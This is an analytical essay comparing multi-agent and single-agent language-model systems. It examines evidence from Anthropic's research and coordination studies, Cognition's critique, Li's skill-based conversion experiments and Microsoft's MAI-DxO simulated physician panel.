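Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents.

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens.
2. The lead agent creates subagents and gives each one part of the question.
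3. The subagents search at the same time, each in its own context, and return condensed findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and creates more subagents if it needs them.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

On Anthropic's internal test, a group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found the correct answers by splitting the job among its subagents, while Opus 4 alone searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

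Separate contexts could help here by reducing how much any one agent has to read. Suppose there are 70 companies, and finding each board means reading about 5,000 tokens of web pages. A single agent would have to read about 350,000 tokens, more than its context can hold. If subagents read the pages and return 200 tokens per company, the lead agent reads only 14,000. The Data Processing Inequality still holds, so the summaries contain no more information than the pages. But the argument for a single agent assumed that all the pages fit in its context, and in this example they don't.

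The size of the gain is hard to interpret. It's a relative figure, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. It also comes from the developer's test of its own product, and the comparison didn't give both sides equal computation. In Anthropic's data, single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a typical multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a typical single agent.

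Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to this extra computation, since a hard question may take more tokens than one agent would spend on it. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. This is only a correlation, but it fits the claim that multi-agent gains come mostly from computation. A fairer test would give one Opus 4 agent the same total number of tokens and let it summarise its context as it goes.

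Anthropic considers multi-agent systems a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's work. In 2025 it put most coding in this category. The results of Kim and colleagues fit this advice, since groups of agents did much better than a single agent in financial analysis and much worse in Minecraft.

### Parallel agents in current products

Coding products have since adopted multiple agents anyway. *Why Future AI Agents Will Be Trained to Work Together*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, names Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as one example. Epoch AI expects large gains only on tasks that can be split into parts with little shared context. It believes most economically important tasks are of this kind, but acknowledges that the true share is unknown. In another product, Claude Managed Agents, a coordinator can send batches of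 work to parallel checkers. Hightower, who writes a newsletter on building such systems, explains that these agents read and write the same files but have separate conversations, so they can exchange long documents without copying them into every context.

A product's success shows that its design can do useful work at a price customers will pay, but not that one agent would have done worse. Testing that requires running one agent on the same jobs with a similar budget, and a company has little commercial reason to do so once its product works.

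Advice is more informative when it goes against a company's interests. Anthropic sells tokens, and its guide estimates that groups of agents use 3 to 10 times as many as one agent on equivalent tasks. Yet the guide also reports that some teams spent months building elaborate groups, then found that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) likewise recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work. These are a vendor's impressions of its customers, not measurements, but they make the popularity of multi-agent products weaker evidence that the products need several agents.

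Anthropic has published one comparison that tests communication on realistic work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could post on a shared forum and review each other's findings. The alternative was a set of agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code. These are the results for the model Claude Mythos Preview:

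| | Independent agents | Coordinating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens per flaw | about 310,000 | about 100,000 |

Coordinating agents and independent agents seemed about equally efficient when Anthropic counted only flaws in each program's core code. Coordination seemed to triple efficiency when all flaws were counted, but the coordinating agents could search anywhere, while the independent ones had to stay within the core. About half of the 266 flaws were outside it. The two methods found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common, so using both would find more than either alone. Both methods used many agents, so this comparison is closer to debate versus voting than to one agent versus a group.

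### Information lost between agents

Splitting up a job can also cause failures that a single agent would avoid. According to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition Does Not Use Multi Agent Systems* (2025), Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, avoids multi-agent systems mainly because context gets lost between agents. An agent that changes a program makes many small decisions as it reads files and asks questions. If it passes on only a summary, the next agent may make conflicting decisions. The suggested remedy is to give every agent the full record of what the others have done, but this removes much of the benefit of separate contexts.

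Anthropic's guide similarly recommends dividing work by context rather than by role, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. In one of its experiments, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Separate agents make more sense for, say, research on markets in Asia and in Europe, because neither agent needs the material the other has read. This counts against groups of agents modelled on a company's job titles, which are also the groups that personas imitate most directly.

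Anthropic's 2026 study measured how well groups of agents combine scattered information. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts shared by all four favored the wrong option, while facts held only by individual agents favored the right one. Groups of copies of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models tested did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than guessing, because the shared facts were misleading. One agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Each model had 400 attempts, so chance can't explain the gap.

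The single agent started with all the information in its context, so the experiment shows that distributing information hurts performance, not that groups reason worse with the same information. This is a strong reason not to split a task that fits in one context. Mythos 5's high score suggests that stronger models can recover much of the lost performance when the information has to be split.

In a harder test, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups had instructions to form specific teams, such as programmers and play testers, and others had a "CEO" agent that assigned the work. Neither kind did much better than groups whose only instructions were to form teams and work together. All the games were bad, so the test may have been too hard to reveal any benefit from roles. As the groups grew, the older models completed a smaller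 share of the code changes they proposed. Two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts mainly by working on different files.

Copies of one model also duplicate each other's choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, even though the agents could communicate. Extra agents add less if they all try the same thing, as Bertalanič and Fortuna's effective team sizes also showed for exam questions.

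*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures more generally, sorting them into 14 types under three headings: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Some types, such as ignoring another agent's input, occur only in groups, while others, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, also affect single agents. The catalogue is useful for debugging a group, but it can't show that one agent would have failed less often.

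### Turning agents into skills

If much of the cost of a group comes from passing messages, one solution is to keep the division of labour but move it into one context. Xu and colleagues did this with one conversation and several model calls. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, goes further and uses a single call. (This isn't the Li who studied mixtures of models.) Li replaces each agent with one or more "skills". A skill consists of a short description, instructions for doing the job and, if necessary, an outside tool. The conversion has three steps:

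1. Break each agent's role into separate abilities, such as reviewing code.
2. Decide whether each ability needs an outside tool or only instructions.
3. Replace the messages between agents with instructions about how each skill should present its result to the next.

Li argues that an exact conversion is possible only if the agents can act in sequence, share one history and run on the same model. These conditions allow pipelines and writer-critic loops but rule out debates, independent samples and groups with private information. Xu and colleagues' simulation proof has much the same limits.

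Li converted three small groups, all running on GPT-4o mini:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, group | Accuracy, one call | Tokens, group | Tokens, one call | Time, group | Time, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 | 10.6 s | 7.5 s |
| HumanEval | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 | 7.2 s | 3.0 s |
| HotpotQA | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 | 11.7 s | 4.6 s |

On average, the single call used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The HumanEval score measures only whether the code has valid syntax, so the tie at 100% is little evidence that the code works equally well. The other scores are consistent with a sample of 50 questions, which would make the differences one question on GSM8K and two on HotpotQA.

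On GSM8K, the model wrote sections labelled "decompose", "solve" and "verify" in a single output, without playing any characters. This is close to the control that many persona studies lack, and it suggests that a group's steps can work without its role names. But Li didn't test a plain chain of thought, so the labelled steps may not have helped.

These conversions needed only three or four skills. A single agent that replaces a large organisation of agents has to choose among many more, so Li tested how well GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini picked the right skill from artificial libraries of 5 to 200. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills but fell to about 20% with 200. Li fitted the results with the formula

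$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (n/\kappa)^{\gamma}},$$

where $n$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy with a small library, $\kappa$ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ controls how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o mini, $\kappa$ was 91.8 and $\gamma$ was 1.72. With $\alpha$ at about 0.97, the formula gives 90% for 20 skills, 72% for 50, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200. Li calls this a phase transition, but those numbers describe a fairly steady decline, not a sudden drop.

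The decline may also be due more to similarity between skills than to the size of the library. The 200 skills came from 40 categories with five skills each. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its members would score about 83% with 20 skills, 61% with 50, 39% with 100 and 20% with 200. The fitted curve is only a little higher, and at 200 skills it is the same. In Li's next experiment, both models chose correctly every time among 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy dropped by 18% to 30% when the 20 skills were ten pairs of similar ones, such as computing a sum and computing an average.

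Choosing a skill in two stages, first a group and then one skill within it, helped with libraries of 60 or more skills. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from about 45% to 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. A single agent can do both stages, so a large library isn't by itself a reason to use separate agents. Li suggests that specialised agents might still do better with very large libraries, but didn't test this. Both models date from 2024, so current models may cope with larger libraries.

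### A simulated panel of physicians

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is the most prominent system built on simulated perspectives. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe it as a panel of five physicians, all played by a single language model:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest conditions and updates their probabilities.
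- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and rejects expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel then agrees to ask the patient a question, order tests or give a diagnosis. One model can play every role without keeping them all in one context, and Nori and colleagues describe the discussion as between "sets of agents". MAI-DxO therefore clearly uses personas on one model, but it is less clear whether it is a single-agent system.

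The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient and has to request everything else from another model that has the case file. Each medical test has an estimated price. The table compares OpenAI's reasoning model o3 alone with panels that also ran on o3.

| Setup | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
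|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several panels and a final choice | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a budget solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The version with several panels was significantly more accurate, but it combined independent runs, and the study includes no comparison with combined runs of o3 alone. The clearest benefit was in cost, which fell by 40% without a budget and by almost 70% with one.

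One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin in the hospital. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

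The role-play itself probably didn't save the money. The prompt for o3 alone didn't mention cost and included the instruction to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis", while the panel had a persona devoted to saving money and a limit of three tests per round. A fairer baseline would give o3 the same instructions about probabilities, contrary evidence and prices, without the doctor personas. Nori and colleagues didn't test a group of separate agents, so the study can't show whether the simulated panel matches one.

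The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. The gains tended to be larger for weaker models, and they were significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. Wang and colleagues found the opposite with SPP, which clearly helped only GPT-4. A structured procedure may help most when a model wouldn't follow one by itself, though o3 also had less room to improve.

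The study also compared MAI-DxO with physicians, and *Science* published it with updated results in October 2026. According to the Korean news report *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026), the system diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly. General physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Specialists or teams would usually handle the hardest cases in a real hospital, so generalists are an easier comparison. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. The lead over physicians doesn't show how much the panel contributed, because o3 alone might have done almost as well, as it did in the 2025 tests.
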